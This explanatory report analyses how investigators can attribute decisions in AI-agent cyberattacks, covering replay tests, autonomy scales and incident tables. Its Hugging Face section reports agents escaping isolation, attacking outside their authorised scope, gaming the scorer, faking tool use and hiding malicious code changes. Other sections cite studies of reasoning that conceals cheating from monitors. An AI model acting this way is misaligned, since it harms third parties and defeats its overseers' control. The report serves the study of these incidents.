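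None of the agent's autonomous attempts achieved a full compromise. The confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. He stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers belonging to others. He also manually attacked a government body in Malaysia over several days, and took extra steps to hide his address when he returned. The agent targeted Chinese systems indiscriminately, so an investigator who inferred the attacker's interests from its targets would have missed the Malaysian body, the victim he cared about most.

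### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

The change of product is easier to interpret than most decisions because the model wrote down its reason. It wrote of Langflow: "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0." It then set out to find a weakness that affected more systems. The note gives a practical reason for leaving and shows no sign of boredom, although UT Austin's article describes the AI as having "got bored with its target".

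The reason is believable because it appears before the switch and fits what the agent did next. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always include what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are old by now, so the rates may not apply to the agents in recent campaigns. But the result shows that a model can give an explanation that looks complete and still omits the deciding factor.

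Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a monitor caught much more cheating when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without revealing that intention. An investigator would therefore want to know whether the model was trained this way, which usually only the provider can say.

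Both studies suggest giving more weight to what a model wrote than to what it left out. If an agent writes that it is entering a server to look for payroll data and then copies payroll data, the text is fairly good evidence of its aim. But an agent may have been looking for payroll data even if its reasoning never mentions it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had no malicious operator whose wishes could explain what the agents did. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

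Two reports published on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI, tried to establish the agents' goals. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It was written by two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

Among the four categories, the attack on Hugging Face clearly counts as against the instruction, because each agent had been told to use one specific flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. Agents often acknowledged this. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's quotations suggest that many of the agents did regard the work as cheating, although METR based this part of its analysis on samples of only 10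 to 30 transcripts. In July, before METR's findings came out, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have seen it that way.

The two reports describe the motive differently. OpenAI describes the intrusion as a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve their tasks, and writes that agents inferred Hugging Face might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. Earlier incidents broadly support this account. On 8 May, an agent with a quite different task couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet and tried to get internet access through the same internal software service that the agents exploited in July.

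METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the "flag", the data that serves as proof of success, without solving the task. But they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly, when in fact OpenAI ran no such check.

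To study motives, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could receive tags for several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
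| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agents had to name one main motive, they chose the scorer in about 60 percent of cases and solutions or other attempts in about 30 percent. METR considers these motives hard to separate because an agent could read records of earlier attempts either to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer worked.

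The reports differ less than they seem to, because "solving the evaluation" could just mean getting a passing score. METR's explanation is better supported on the narrower question, because the agents could already produce valid flags two days before the attack began. If they had only wanted a correct answer, they could have submitted one and stopped. This evidence comes from the agents' actions, so it doesn't depend on how anyone tagged their reasoning.

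METR had no time to inspect the tags closely and was cautious about them. The AI analysts that produced them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the attackers. METR found that these analysts often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one analyst didn't make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it wrote an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR saw no case of its analysts lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The sample is also limited, because agents that joined at the busiest hour may have had different reasons from those that started the attack.

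About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked tool use, in which the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique. A search for agents manipulating their written reasoning found none, so the reasoning may have been more reliable than the list of commands in this case, which is unusual. One explanation METR considers for the lack of manipulation is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on such reasoning, so the agents may have learned to write it without adjusting for a scorer.

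Agents also gave each other orders. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. METR notes that agents may have taken such messages for instructions. An assigned action was named for the agent that received it, but it was still the group's initiative because no person had ordered it. In a criminal campaign with many agents, an investigator would have to trace each assignment to its origin before attributing it to the operator.

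OpenAI's separate post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents' initiative also came partly from OpenAI's training of the main model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. An action that no operator wanted may therefore still reflect a developer's choices.

### Replay as a test

Replay is a more direct way to find out whether an instruction led to an action. An investigator restores the agent to its state just before the action, runs it many times with the original instruction, and then runs it the same number of times with only the instruction changed.

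Suppose that with the original instruction the agent takes the action in 18 of 20 runs, and without the relevant sentence it does so in 3 of 20. The instruction raised the rate from 15 to 90 percent. With so few runs, the true rates could be anywhere from about 5 to 36 percent and from 70 to 97 percent, but these ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If p₁ is the rate with the sentence and p₀ the rate without it, then:

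share of cases due to the instruction = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = (0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90 = 83 percent

In the other 17 percent of the cases, the agent would have taken the action anyway. The formula assumes that the sentence never discourages the agent. If the agent had taken the action in 17 of 20 runs without the sentence, the share due to the instruction would be only 6 percent, and the action would mostly reflect the agent's own tendency. That wouldn't clear the operator, who might have known about the tendency and relied on it.

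Changing one element works better than deleting the whole instruction, which leaves the agent with nothing to do. For the water utility, an investigator could give Claude the original task in a simulated network and count how often it tried to log in to the industrial server without being told to. A second set of runs could replace that server with an ordinary one that had the same login page. If the attempts became much rarer, the server's industrial role was probably why Claude had tried to log in.

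Investigators can rarely run this test properly. The model may no longer be available. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and METR couldn't query it. Providers also update and retire commercial models, and a replay with a successor tests a different agent. In other cases the instruction is missing, as with JADEPUFFER, or later messages may have disappeared, as in Unit 42's session.

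To replay an attack, an investigator needs the model, the instruction, a copy of what the agent had seen, and a safe imitation of the victim's systems. The model may behave differently if it recognises the imitation as a test. Many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the agents influenced each other throughout. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, even though it did not replay the attack.

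Replay also works badly for rare actions. If an agent does something in one run out of 1,000, there is a 98 percent chance that it won't appear in any of 20 replays. The main message board in the Hugging Face case may have begun with such an action, since one agent among tens of thousands set it up.

### A definition of intention that investigators can test

A replay can show that an instruction caused an action without showing what the action was for. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a way to define an action's purpose. Under their definition, a person acted to bring about an outcome if they would have had no reason to prefer that action over some alternative had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

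Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed a related definition for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), and showed how to infer intentions from the behaviour of trained agents and language models. Theirs is the more useful definition for an investigator, because it points to an experiment and requires no view on whether a model has experiences. In a simplified form, let a be what the agent did, b its best alternative, and EU the expected utility, meaning how well an option serves the agent's aims on average. The agent did a in order to bring about outcome O if:

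EU(b) < EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with O guaranteed)

Suppose an agent attacks a server to get the scorer's code. The agent values the code at 10 and the attack itself at -3, so attacking is worth 7 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent were guaranteed the code either way, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is more than 7, and it would not attack. Getting the code was therefore an intended outcome. Now suppose the attack also slows the server down, which is worth nothing to the agent. If the server were guaranteed to be slow either way, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the agent would still attack, so the slowdown was only a side effect.

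The matching experiment is to give the agent what it seems to want and see whether it stops. Suppose agents attack Hugging Face in 18 of 20 replays, but in only 4 of 20 after receiving the scorer's code and in 15 of 20 after receiving the task solutions. The code would then be the main reason for the attacks. METR's overlapping tags suggest that agents may have wanted both, so an investigator should also try giving them the two together. Both definitions allow for this because they cover sets of outcomes.

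Nobody can run this experiment on OpenAI's deactivated model, but campaigns sometimes contain a natural version of it. In the Hugging Face case, the coordinating agent hoped that the company's systems would be connected to the programs it had to attack. It appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection, which suggests the connection was one of its reasons for taking part, although METR cautions that the agent may have run out of budget.

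The same reasoning applies to people. The attacker Unit 42 described had several victims, but he kept returning to the Malaysian government body. He would have had little reason to spend several days on one victim if any successful break-in would have satisfied him. His behaviour is better evidence of a specific interest than anything the agent did for him.

### When the operator lied to the agent

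Some operators give the agent a false account of the task, for example by describing a theft as an authorised security test. Suppose an agent believes such an account and copies a company's customer database. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intended to copy the data, because it would have had no reason to act if someone had already supplied a copy. The operator intended a theft, but the agent didn't, since harming the company served none of the agent's aims. Similarly, the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency treats someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as the one who committed it.

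The lie doesn't change who made the smaller decisions. The campaign's purpose is attributed to the operator, but if the agent chose which server to search, that choice still counts toward the share the agent decided, because the operator didn't have to make it.

A false account does complicate the four categories, because an action can fit the story and frustrate the real plan, or the reverse.

| Agent's action | Compared with what the operator told it | Compared with what the operator wanted |
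|---|---|---|
| Copies the database it was told to test | Named | Wanted |
| Warns the company's security staff about a serious flaw | Chosen within the goal of a test | Unwanted |
| Moves on to a second company that the test didn't cover | Outside the instruction | Probably welcome |

An investigator should sort the agent's actions by what the operator told it, because it had nothing else to follow. The investigator should make a separate finding about what the operator wanted, using other evidence such as what he did with the data. If the operator named one company and the agent moved on to a second, that counts as the agent exceeding its instructions, even if the operator was delighted.

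Replaying the task with the false account and then with the true one could also show how much the lie mattered. If the agent carries out the task in 18 of 20 runs with the false account and in none with the true one, the attack depended on deceiving it. If it still carries out the task in 17 of 20 runs with the true account, the deception made little difference, and the agent's ignorance is a poor explanation for what it did.

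The agent's reasoning may also help show whether it believed the story. If the agent never questions it, that is weak evidence of belief. An agent is harder to describe as deceived if it writes that the story looks false and carries on. This is a realistic possibility, since many agents in the Hugging Face transcripts acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway.

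## Grading different campaigns on one scale

Percentages such as Anthropic's for GTG-1002 and Gambit's for the Mexican breach are hard to compare because they measure different things. Some researchers instead assign each campaign a level based on the role people played, for example whether an operator had to approve each break-in. Investigators can often determine people's role from incomplete records, and they can ask the same question about any campaign.

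Levels are less precise than percentages, and they are ranks rather than amounts. A Level 4 campaign isn't twice as autonomous as a Level 2 campaign, so averaging the levels of several campaigns gives a number with no clear meaning.

### Two scales for security agents

Mayoral-Vilches, who distinguished automation from autonomy, also proposed a six-level scale. He adapted it from SAE J3016, the standard that grades cars from no automation to full self-driving.

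| Level | What the system does | What people do | Comparable car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No tools | Nothing | Everything | No assistance |
| 1. Manual tools | Carries out commands | Make every decision | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2. LLM-assisted | Suggests plans and writes code | Carry out and supervise every action | Steers and accelerates under constant monitoring |
| 3. Semi-automated | Completes whole attack sequences in well-defined situations | Handle unusual cases and check results | Drives on motorways with a driver ready to take over |
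| 4. Cybersecurity AI | Covers the whole security assessment, including fixes | Oversee it, with minimum intervention | Drives itself in limited conditions |
| 5. Autonomous | Handles every task in all conditions | Nothing | Needs no steering wheel |

Mayoral-Vilches considers Level 0 practically impossible, since even a text editor is a tool, and in 2025 he regarded Level 5 as aspirational. Under his rule, which is easy to apply to a log, a system that can't continue without a human click is at Level 3 at most.

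He designed the scale for products that test a company's security, and its upper levels don't suit crimes well. In his table, the only task that separates Level 4 from Level 3 is mitigation (fixing the weaknesses found), which a thief has no reason to do. An investigator grading an attack therefore has to rely on the scale's description of Level 4 as needing minimum human intervention. A single campaign also can't establish Level 5, because it would only show that the agent coped with those particular victims.

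Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, use a simpler scale to classify the systems in their review of 274 papers:

- **Level 0:** the system only makes recommendations.
- **Level 1:** it assists a human operator as a copilot.
- **Level 2:** it carries out parts of a workflow independently but needs approval at critical decision points.
- **Level 3:** it plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human intervention.

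These levels describe how much authority a system's designers gave it. Two agents running the same model can be at Level 1 and Level 3 if a person has to approve the actions of only one of them. Lassiter and Bent instead treat autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. An investigator has to keep both designed authority and capacity separate from what the agent did in the campaign. The agent whose instructions Symantec captured was at Level 3 by design, but nobody knows whether it ever worked that way.

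### Grading GTG-1002

In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude carried out long sequences of work, but operators had to approve the move to the next stage. The campaign is therefore Level 3 on Mayoral-Vilches's scale and Level 2 on the scale from Shahriar and colleagues. Both levels fit the description "independent work between approvals", but changing one fact about the campaign at a time shows that the scales measure different things.

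| Version of the campaign | Mayoral-Vilches (0 to 5) | Shahriar and colleagues (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic described it | 3 | 2 |
| The same work without approvals | 4 | 3 |
| The same approvals, but Claude only runs a fixed list of commands between them | Probably 1 | 2 |

If the operators had removed the approvals, both grades would have gone up. But if they had kept the approvals and written all of Claude's commands in advance, only Mayoral-Vilches's grade would have fallen, because his scale takes account of whether the system plans. Shahriar and colleagues' grade depends on who has to give permission, so it would have stayed at Level 2 even though Claude would have made almost none of the decisions.

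An agent can also perform a large share of a campaign and still be rated at a low level. For example, an agent that types every command, but only on direct orders, is a copilot at Level 1.

### Anthropic's range from September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It places the computer intrusions and several groups along a range of autonomy. The prefix GTG in the groups' names stands for Generative Threat Group.

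| Position on the range | Groups Anthropic places there |
|---|---|
| Claude helps in conversation, as an engineering assistant | None named |
| Claude executes the operation, and a human makes each targeting decision | GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group |
| Several agents work against multiple victims in parallel for hours or days, with minimal human input | GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion collective; GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor; GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist |
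| Scheduled jobs run with no human involved | GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group; GTG-20006 again |

The cases near the autonomous end involved a lot of parallel work. One ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of the work. GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. GTG-50029, apparently one person, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

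Anthropic gives no cut-offs for the range, such as a number of hours or of human messages, so someone else would struggle to place a new case on it. The descriptions also mix two criteria, who chooses the targets and how long the agents work unsupervised. GTG-1002 could go in the second row because its operators chose every target, or in the third because its agents worked for hours against several victims at once.

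Anthropic attaches two caveats to the range. The first is that humans kept the decisions that mattered most to them and were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from what they found and reviewing results. Most of these decisions come at the beginning or end of a campaign, so an agent could be at the top of either scale during the intrusion while people decided whom to attack and what to do with the proceeds.

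This caveat seems to conflict with Anthropic's June analysis, in which Guru and colleagues listed "the autonomous selection of targets" among the behaviours that distinguish the most dangerous users. The two are compatible if "target" means an organisation in one case and a system inside it in the other. Some cases fall in between. GTG-10007's scanning software started from sectors the group had chosen and used the findings of each round to add targets for the next, so it chose at least some of the organisations to scan. An investigator should therefore record the two kinds of choice separately.

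Anthropic's second caveat is that autonomy and harm are separate axes. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the damage also depends on other things, such as who the victim is. Anthropic says a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it describes, but doesn't specify which ones.

A high autonomy grade is a poor guide to how serious a case was. The fully unattended part of GTG-10007's work was a fleet of 13 agents that collected material on a schedule, much of it from publicly accessible military and government websites. This collection was extremely autonomous but probably did far less harm than the group's intrusions, in which its operators took a direct part. GTG-50020 ran autonomous attacks but never gained the access it sought to an unreleased Claude model.

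### A profile by stage

GTG-20006 appears twice in Anthropic's range because its agents had different amounts of freedom at different stages. Grading each stage separately keeps both placements, which a single grade can't do. The table applies Shahriar and colleagues' levels to Anthropic's descriptions of two campaigns. Anthropic didn't assign these grades, and some of them are debatable.

| Stage | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 |
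|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | No agent role reported | 1: AI helped build lists, and people decided |
| Gathering information and preparing tools | 3: Claude searched for weaknesses on its own | 3: agents rebuilt the group's tools when defences recognised them |
| Breaking in | 2: operators approved | 2: automated workflows contacted victims whom people had chosen |
| Extending access | 2: operators approved | 1: Claude ran commands under the operators' direction |
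| Collecting and removing data | 2: operators approved | 3: scheduled jobs copied victims' cloud storage |
| Using or selling the data | No agent role reported | No agent role reported |

Both campaigns have a highest grade of 3 and a median of 2 across the graded stages, but their operators were involved at different points. GTG-1002's operators returned at each stage from the break-in onwards, while GTG-20006's were most involved inside the victims' networks and could leave some of the collection running unattended. Publishing only the highest grade or the median would make the campaigns look equally autonomous and hide where in each one a provider would need to look for signs of a human operator.

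A profile also works better when evidence is missing. An investigator who has no records of how a group sold its data can leave that stage blank and grade the others. To give an overall grade, they would have to ignore the gap or guess.

Two campaigns' profiles can't always be ranked, because one campaign may be more autonomous in breaking in and less autonomous in removing data. This mixed result often describes the difference accurately, and a reader who cares about only one stage can still compare the campaigns on that stage.

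### What ATT&CK records

ATT&CK would suit such profiles because investigators already use its tactics as a shared list of stages. But in June 2026 it still lacked identifiers for the behaviour that Guru and colleagues considered most dangerous, including an agent changing course, orchestrating a whole attack and executing steps without human intervention.

Counting the techniques that ATT&CK does list can't fill these gaps. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median account in their study used 16, but several accounts they rated as low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because of how its agents linked the techniques.

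Guru and colleagues, who used version 18 of MITRE's catalogue, proposed adding categories that cut across the existing ones, and reported that Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE. MITRE has since expanded its coverage of AI, but mostly not in the way they proposed. According to the security company SCYTHE, version 19, from April 2026, introduced techniques called "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services". Both describe something an attacker does with AI, and neither records who made a decision.

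Version 20 followed on 13 October. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a new entry on the Mexican government breach. The main catalogue, which covers ordinary company networks, now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, up from 222 and 475 in the April edition of *Updates* (2026), a net increase of nine. Rees also counts nine additions in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, including AI prompt injection, which is an attack on AI systems rather than an autonomous attack by them.

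The number of tactics stayed at 15, so MITRE did not add orchestration as a separate stage or goal. Its summary of the release doesn't mention autonomy or decisions by agents, and nothing in it suggests that MITRE has adopted the cross-cutting categories. One of the new techniques could still cover part of the gap.

ATT&CK already contains some of the missing information as ordinary text. In its entry on GTG-1002, MITRE writes that Claude collected data "without human direction", and that the attackers reviewed and approved Claude's summary before removing data. To find this, a reader has to go through the descriptions of 26 techniques and sub-techniques one at a time. Doing the same for all 61 campaigns in the catalogue would be slow, and attackers may have approved a step even where the description doesn't mention it.

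Adding a field to each recorded use of a technique would probably help more than adding a new technique called "autonomous orchestration". The field could state whether an operator, an agent, a rule in the harness or someone unknown chose the step. Readers could then see where an agent had orchestrated something, which the new technique alone would not show.

### Abid and Nanda's five metrics

*Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response* (Abid and Nanda, 2025) proposes five measures for attacks that involve AI and tries them on two invented scenarios. In the first, a criminal with a stolen login uses a company's AI assistant to write 45 deceptive emails. In the second, a former contractor who still has access to a law firm's systems uses AI to process more than 200 confidential documents.

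| Metric | Calculation | Stolen login | Former contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-AI-Leverage | Time of the first malicious prompt − time of first access | 18 minutes | 210 minutes |
| AI Amplification Ratio | Attacker's actions conducted via AI ÷ all the attacker's actions | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Detection Coverage | AI activities logged or flagged ÷ all the attacker's AI activities | 44.4% | 50.0% |
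| Containment Latency | Time the attacker lost access to the AI − time of detection | 65 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Forensic Coverage Score | Records recovered ÷ records needed for a full reconstruction | 30% | 75.3% |

Only the AI Amplification Ratio resembles a performed share. It covers any action conducted via AI, so it can include work that a person did with an assistant's help. Its counting rules are more explicit than anything Anthropic or Gambit has published. An email counts once no matter how many people receive it, and repeated attempts within one sequence count as a single action. If investigators can't confirm that AI was involved in an action, they count it as conventional, and they should report any remaining uncertainty as a range.

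The rating bands for this ratio don't fit its definition. Abid and Nanda rate a ratio of up to 1.0 as "good", up to 2.0 as "moderate" and anything higher as "poor". But the ratio divides a part by its total, so it can't exceed 1. Even an attack carried out entirely by AI would be rated "good", which they interpret as AI having had little or no influence. They write that the ratio may exceed 1.0 when AI makes an attacker disproportionately effective, but that would need a different formula.

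The paper makes a smaller error in the second scenario, rating a containment time of 22 minutes as "moderate" although its own limit for that rating is 20 minutes. The calculations are still usable without the ratings.

Time-to-AI-Leverage suits attackers who first break in and then use the victim's AI. It would be negative for GTG-1002, because Claude was already working before the group had access to anything. The remaining three metrics mostly measure how well the victim noticed, stopped and reconstructed the attack.

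The Forensic Coverage Score would be useful to report alongside any published share. An estimate that an agent did 90 percent of the work is more reliable if investigators recovered 95 percent of the records they needed than if they recovered 30 percent. But calculating the score requires deciding how many records a full reconstruction needs, which is hard when nobody knows what is missing.

### Agreement between coders

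Levels, profiles and counts of decisions all depend on judgement. In the Mexican breach, for example, one investigator could call Claude a Level 1 copilot because the attacker prompted it so often, while another could argue that it carried out parts of the work independently and belonged at Level 2. If two people often grade the same evidence differently, differences between published grades may reflect only who did the grading.

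The usual check is to have two people, called coders, grade the same cases independently. Suppose they use three categories to grade 100 stages from various campaigns.

| First coder's grade | Second coder: human directed | Second coder: human approved | Second coder: agent acted alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human directed | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Human approved | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |
| Agent acted alone | 7 | 5 | 13 | 25 |
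| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 45 + 12 + 13 = 70 stages, or 70 percent, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The first coder chose "human directed" for 50 percent of stages and the second chose it for 60 percent, so if they had graded at random in those proportions, both would have chosen it for 30 percent of stages. The other two categories add 5 percent each, which brings the agreement expected by chance to 40 percent.

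Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

The coders' kappa was 0.5, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A one-level difference between two campaigns graded by different people therefore isn't strong evidence that the campaigns really differ.

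The basic kappa formula treats all disagreements alike, although confusing "human directed" with "agent acted alone" is worse than being one category off. A weighted kappa can count one-category disagreements half as much as those between the two extremes. In this example, the weighted kappa is 0.54, only slightly higher than the basic kappa, because nine of the 30 disagreements were between the extremes. The coders should review those nine first, since they probably read the rules differently or relied on different records.

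Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two coders each grade 95 of 100 stages as "agent acted alone" and agree on 92. Chance agreement would be 90.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.16. This could easily happen with published threat reports, because companies tend to choose striking cases. Anthropic, for example, says its September cases are notable and novel rather than typical. Investigators should therefore publish the full table of grades alongside kappa.

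Two coders can agree perfectly on a wrong grade if both relied on the same inaccurate press release.

### A minimum record

A later reader may prefer a different unit, scale or set of stages. To recalculate the shares, they need the underlying record and not just the result. Abid and Nanda's minimum set of evidence is a good start. It consists of prompts and responses, the model's version and use of tools, user and session identifiers, timestamps, and the outputs the AI produced. These cover the AI's side of a campaign, but they leave out work done by hand and do not identify who made each decision. A fuller record would contain:

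- **Scope:** the stages and victims included, whether failed attempts count, which records the investigator had and which were missing.
- **System:** the model and its version, the harness, and the number of agents.
- **Actions:** for each action or batch, the time, stage, victim, result, and whether an agent, a person, a script or someone unknown performed it.
- **Operator's input:** the time of each message and whether it gave an instruction, approved or refused a step, or only supplied information.
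- **Decisions:** for each decision point, the alternatives, who chose, any instruction that covered the choice, and the evidence for that finding.

Much of this can be public without helping other attackers or exposing victims. An investigator can replace victims' names with codes, describe prompts by type, and count commands without printing them. Here is a short version for an invented campaign with one victim:

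| Stage | Commands | Performed by | Decision | Decided by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | 0 | – | Which company to attack | Operator | First message |
| Gathering information | 400 | Agent | Which systems to concentrate on | Agent | No instruction named any |
| Breaking in | 40 | Agent | Whether to go ahead | Operator | Approved after six minutes' review |
| Extending access | 60 | Operator | Which account to use | Unknown | Messages missing |
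| Collecting data | 450 | Agent | What to copy | Agent | Instruction left it open |
| Selling the data | 50 | Unknown | Which buyer to accept | Operator | Operator's chat with the buyer |

The agent performed 890 of the 1,000 commands, and nobody knows who performed another 50, so its performed share is between 89 and 94 percent. It made two of the six decisions and possibly a third, so its decided share is between 33 and 50 percent. For the intrusion alone, which excludes the first and last rows, the performed share is 94 percent (890 of 950) and the decided share is between 50 and 75 percent.

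## Whether the incidents show a trend

The published accounts of real campaigns fall well short of such a record, so anyone looking for a trend has to rely on the figures investigators released. The investigators counted different things, and nobody picked the cases to be representative, so the apparent rise in the AI's share may not reflect a trend. Anthropic described a campaign from mid-2025 as directed by humans, and in November 2026 Google described a system that found and exploited flaws with no human in the loop.

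### The cases by date of activity

In the earliest case in the table, an attacker used Claude Code, with a file of standing instructions, to extort 17 organisations. Anthropic (2025) calls the attacker GTG-2002 and presents the case as new because coding agents were carrying out operations on victims' networks.

Several cases date from 2026. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes an agent that broke into a network and took an internal database within an hour. In the second quarter, one attacker built and launched a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. JADEPUFFER's attack took place in late June, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*.

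In August, attackers hit hundreds of organisations that used PaperCut print management software. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that they probably used AI to prepare the attack and draw up a list of targets. Google tracked someone who used a customised version of PentAGI, an open-source system of agents, to probe organisations in Asia.

The table leaves out the Hugging Face intrusion because no malicious operator ordered it.

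| Active | Case | Reported by | Record | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | Extortion of 17 organisations (GTG-2002) | Anthropic | Provider's logs | – | No share; described as human-directed |
| September 2025 | Espionage (GTG-1002) | Anthropic | Provider's logs | "Tactical work" | 80 to 90% |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Mexican government breach | Gambit Security | Attacker's conversation logs | Remote commands | About 75% |
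| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | ShinyHunters affiliate | Anthropic | Provider's logs | "The work" | "Nearly all" |
| April to June 2026 | Theft of login details | Google | Incident response | Time to build and launch | Under 6 hours |
| By May 2026 | Theft of an internal database | Sysdig | Observed attack | Time taken | Within an hour |
| 7 May 2026 | DeepSeek and Hermes Agent | Unit 42 | Agent's session logs | Full compromises by the agent | 0 |
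| Late June 2026 | JADEPUFFER | Sysdig | Activity on an attacked machine | Programs sent | More than 600 |
| Summer 2026 | Hijacking of AI services | Symantec | Decoy | Steps allowed without approval | Up to 100,000 |
| August 2026 | PaperCut customers | Google | Not specified | Organisations hit | Hundreds |
| August to October 2026 | PentAGI in Asia | Google | Not specified | – | None |
| September to October 2026 | Attacks on online shops | NorForge | Attacker's control panels | Unattended time per successful breach | About 23 hours |
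| Quarter before November 2026 | exploit_agent | Google | Files on attacker's server | – | No share; "without a human in the loop" |

### Which rows can be compared

Only two of the 13 rows give a percentage, and their units differ, so the apparent fall from 80–90% to about 75% is not evidence of a trend.

Anthropic's three rows look more promising as evidence of a trend because they come from one company and one kind of log. They go from a human-directed campaign, to one where AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, to one where it did "nearly all of the work".

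The extortion case is an uncertain starting point for that sequence because Anthropic has described it in two ways. In August 2025 Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic contrasted the case with GTG-1002 and stressed that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the extortion case. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can carry out a whole operation under someone else's direction. But if Anthropic had calculated the share of the work that Claude performed in the extortion case, it might have been as high as in GTG-1002. The share would then have stayed flat, and the escalation would be that people intervened less often.

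The end point is also vague. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliate first broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. "Nearly all of the work" could refer to that whole operation or only to the 34 hours in which the affiliate took login tokens.

The three attackers were also very different: a lone criminal, a state-sponsored espionage group and an extortion crew. A state group may insist on human approval because a botched operation could embarrass its government, while an extortionist has less reason to be careful. Some of the difference between the cases is probably due to the type of attacker rather than a change over time.

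Agents worked unattended for one to six hours per instruction in GTG-1002, and for about 23 hours in NorForge's case a year later. This is the strongest sign of change among these cases, because both figures describe agents used against real victims. It is still only modest evidence, since Anthropic selected its two examples and NorForge's figure is an average.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

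A better series would apply one method to many cases. Guru and colleagues came closest to this in their study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three component scores.

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's malicious intent was, their technical skill, what threat intelligence linked them to, and how they tried to avoid detection |
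| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how well the user's way of accessing it suits automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

An account with 20 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 10 for impact would score 55. The total places each account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

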